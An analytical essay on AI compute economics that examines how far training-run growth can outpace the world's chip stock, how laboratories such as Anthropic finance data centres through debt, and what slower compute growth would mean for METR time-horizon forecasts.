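The first stock figure is the roughest, because it assumes that quarterly chip sales rose steadily through 2023. Astra's share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0%, and post-training would add to it. Even so, the share does not appear to have grown 1.8-fold a year, which would have raised it almost eightfold between GPT-4 and Astra. Chip sales surged in 2023 and 2024, which let the stock keep pace with the largest runs. The gap between 4.5 and 2.5 would arise if runs returned to their long-run trend while the stock kept growing at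 its present, slower rate.

### How far each factor can rise

No laboratory will use all the world's chips for one run, so the limit is well below 100%. The next table shows how long each factor's rise to a generous but imaginable ceiling would cover a yearly gap of 1.8-fold.

| Factor | Astra, mid-2026 | Assumed ceiling | Gain | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's share of the stock | 11% | 30% | 2.7× | 1.7 |
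| Fraction given to the run | 7% | 30% | 4.3× | 2.5 |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 200 days | 2× | 1.2 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 1.25× | 0.4 |

Together, these factors allow a run 29 times as large as growth in the stock alone would, which is enough for nearly six years, until early 2032. A run lasting a full year would add another year, and switching to 4-bit arithmetic would add slightly more than a year.

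The fraction of a laboratory's chips given to the training run has the most room to grow. A laboratory can raise it without buying more chips, but only by taking them from experiments and customers. If a laboratory held 30% of the world's stock and gave 30% of its fleet to one run, the run would use 9% of the stock. The largest single site, Colossus 2, held 3.5% in mid-2026, so the laboratory would also have to link sites. Utilisation has the least room to grow, and reinforcement learning may even lower it, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and far less for reinforcement learning.

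A laboratory's share of the world's AI chips stops rising when other buyers will no longer give up theirs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, expected the largest two or three developers to have a share of 15 to 20% by the end of 2027. OpenAI would reach about 21% by then if its compute grew fourfold a year and the world's stock grew 2.6-fold. *Compute Forecast* also projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025, to 100 million H100e. That implies about 28 million in mid-2026, slightly less than the 32 million estimated here.

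### Must run growth fall to stock growth?

In the long run, growth in the compute used for training runs must slow to match growth in the stock of chips, because every other factor has a ceiling. The stock is unlikely to grow fast enough to prevent this slowdown, because of the cost. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories have taken all the chips they can get from others, fourfold annual growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with cheaper computing. That spending was already nearing $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more doublings would bring it to about 15%.

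Lead times are another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent $30 million of GPUs almost immediately, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years and one costing $10 to 30 billion takes two to three. A new chip factory, at around $300 billion of investment, takes four to five years. Laboratories therefore have to commit to larger investments earlier, often before they know whether the last one paid off.

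Recent construction only partly fits those lead times. Abilene, at about $31 billion, took 29 months. But Colossus 2 took about 13 months from the start of work on the site to reach a size that Epoch AI values at $18.6 billion.

A limit on the stock of chips also can't explain the size of the runs in 2025 and 2026. Astra used less than 1% of the world's chips, and OpenAI could have made it several times larger with hardware it already had. Runs will eventually have to grow at closer to the same rate as the stock, probably from the early 2030s if laboratories make them as large as their chips allow. If runs grow more slowly before then, it will be because laboratories have better uses for their chips or cannot link enough of them.

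### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to keep growing fast because they still have most of the market to expand into. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A company with revenue like this can outbid most other users of AI chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

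The laboratories cannot all keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips. The combined compute of the five in Epoch AI's data grew 4.2-fold in 2025. If that continued while the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, they would need every chip in the world by mid-2028. Some of the growth will therefore have to come at the expense of other laboratories, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's parent company. That deal increased Anthropic's share but not the combined share of the five.

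A larger share of compute also doesn't have to lead to larger training runs. OpenAI used its 2025 gain to serve users, and it still faces pressure to do so. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

### Whether lenders will pay for it

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pay for this expansion out of profits, but Epoch AI's study of Anthropic shows how they can borrow for it. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

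About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and if they stop, the lenders can recover some of their money from the racks. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, guarantees much of the rest.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest |
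|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

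Without Broadcom's guarantee and the right to be repaid first, the A2 lenders might have asked for 8.5%, which would cost about $660 million more a year. That is under 2% of the nearly $40 billion a year Anthropic now spends on compute, so the price of borrowing is not the obstacle.

The amount of capacity OpenAI has forecast for 2027, in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, is a more serious question. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, OpenAI would have to add 6 to 7 GW in twelve months, at a cost of roughly $250 billion. That is five times the debt Epoch AI found for Anthropic.

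Broadcom and the lenders want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, but Broadcom may not be able to guarantee that much debt. At $30 billion of guaranteed debt per gigawatt, it would have to guarantee as much as $600 billion, or nine years of its AI chip revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Its exposure falls as customers pay, but lenders would probably have to take much more of the risk themselves. So far they have taken $4.5 billion of it on the TPU systems.

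Unlike Epoch AI, The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to build data centres. The executives know the credit market well, but their companies don't have a backer like Google or Broadcom on every deal, and they have an interest in attracting investors. The two conclusions may apply to different borrowers. Anthropic's loans are good evidence that money did not limit the leading laboratories' growth in 2026, but weak evidence about 2028, when the sums will be several times larger and the first five-year leases will still be running.

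### Whether run size still measures scaling

GPT-5 is the best evidence that training runs don't necessarily grow with a company's total compute, because its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's total R&D compute rose. Epoch AI also points out that a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller model's total.

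The final run has also become a smaller part of OpenAI's budget. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5's run cost roughly $400 million, or 6% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Published estimates of the cost of Astra's pre-training range from $500 million to $1 billion, or 1 to 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

Capabilities meanwhile kept rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166, four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch AI changed its method for the index that month, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.)

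The index alone does not prove that run size has stopped mattering. Astra was also OpenAI's largest training project, so its higher score could come from the larger run, better post-training or both. Run size will become more informative again once post-training is a large part of the final run.

Total R&D compute is the better measure for now, but the stock of chips still limits it, because experiments need the same chips as final runs. OpenAI's R&D compute grew 3.1-fold in 2025, almost exactly as fast as the world's stock. If laboratories have already been improving their models with R&D compute that grows no faster than the stock, a return to that rate for final runs would be a smaller change than the gap between 4.5 and 2.5 suggests.

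### What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

Slower growth in the chip stock itself would matter more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how such a slowdown would affect the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

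In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, which improve because laboratories spend compute on research. Slower compute growth therefore slows the time horizon's growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. As a result, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

If a laboratory's compute growth slowed from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, its exponential growth rate would fall by about a third, since ln(2.5) ÷ ln(4) = 0.66. Each doubling of the time horizon would then take about 1.5 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues illustrate the effect with OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which imply slower compute growth. In their illustration, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033.

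The proportional relationship is hard to test, because compute and time horizons have risen together for the whole period. A model in which compute mattered much less would fit the same two trends. The theory also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. If they can, a slowdown in compute would delay capabilities by less than the theory predicts.

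The 2033 date also depends on spending forecasts from 2025. OpenAI planned to triple its compute in 2026, slightly faster than it grew in 2025, so the slowdown had not yet begun. OpenAI's compute could keep growing faster than the world's stock for several more years, in which case a forecast based on the stock alone would put the delay too early.
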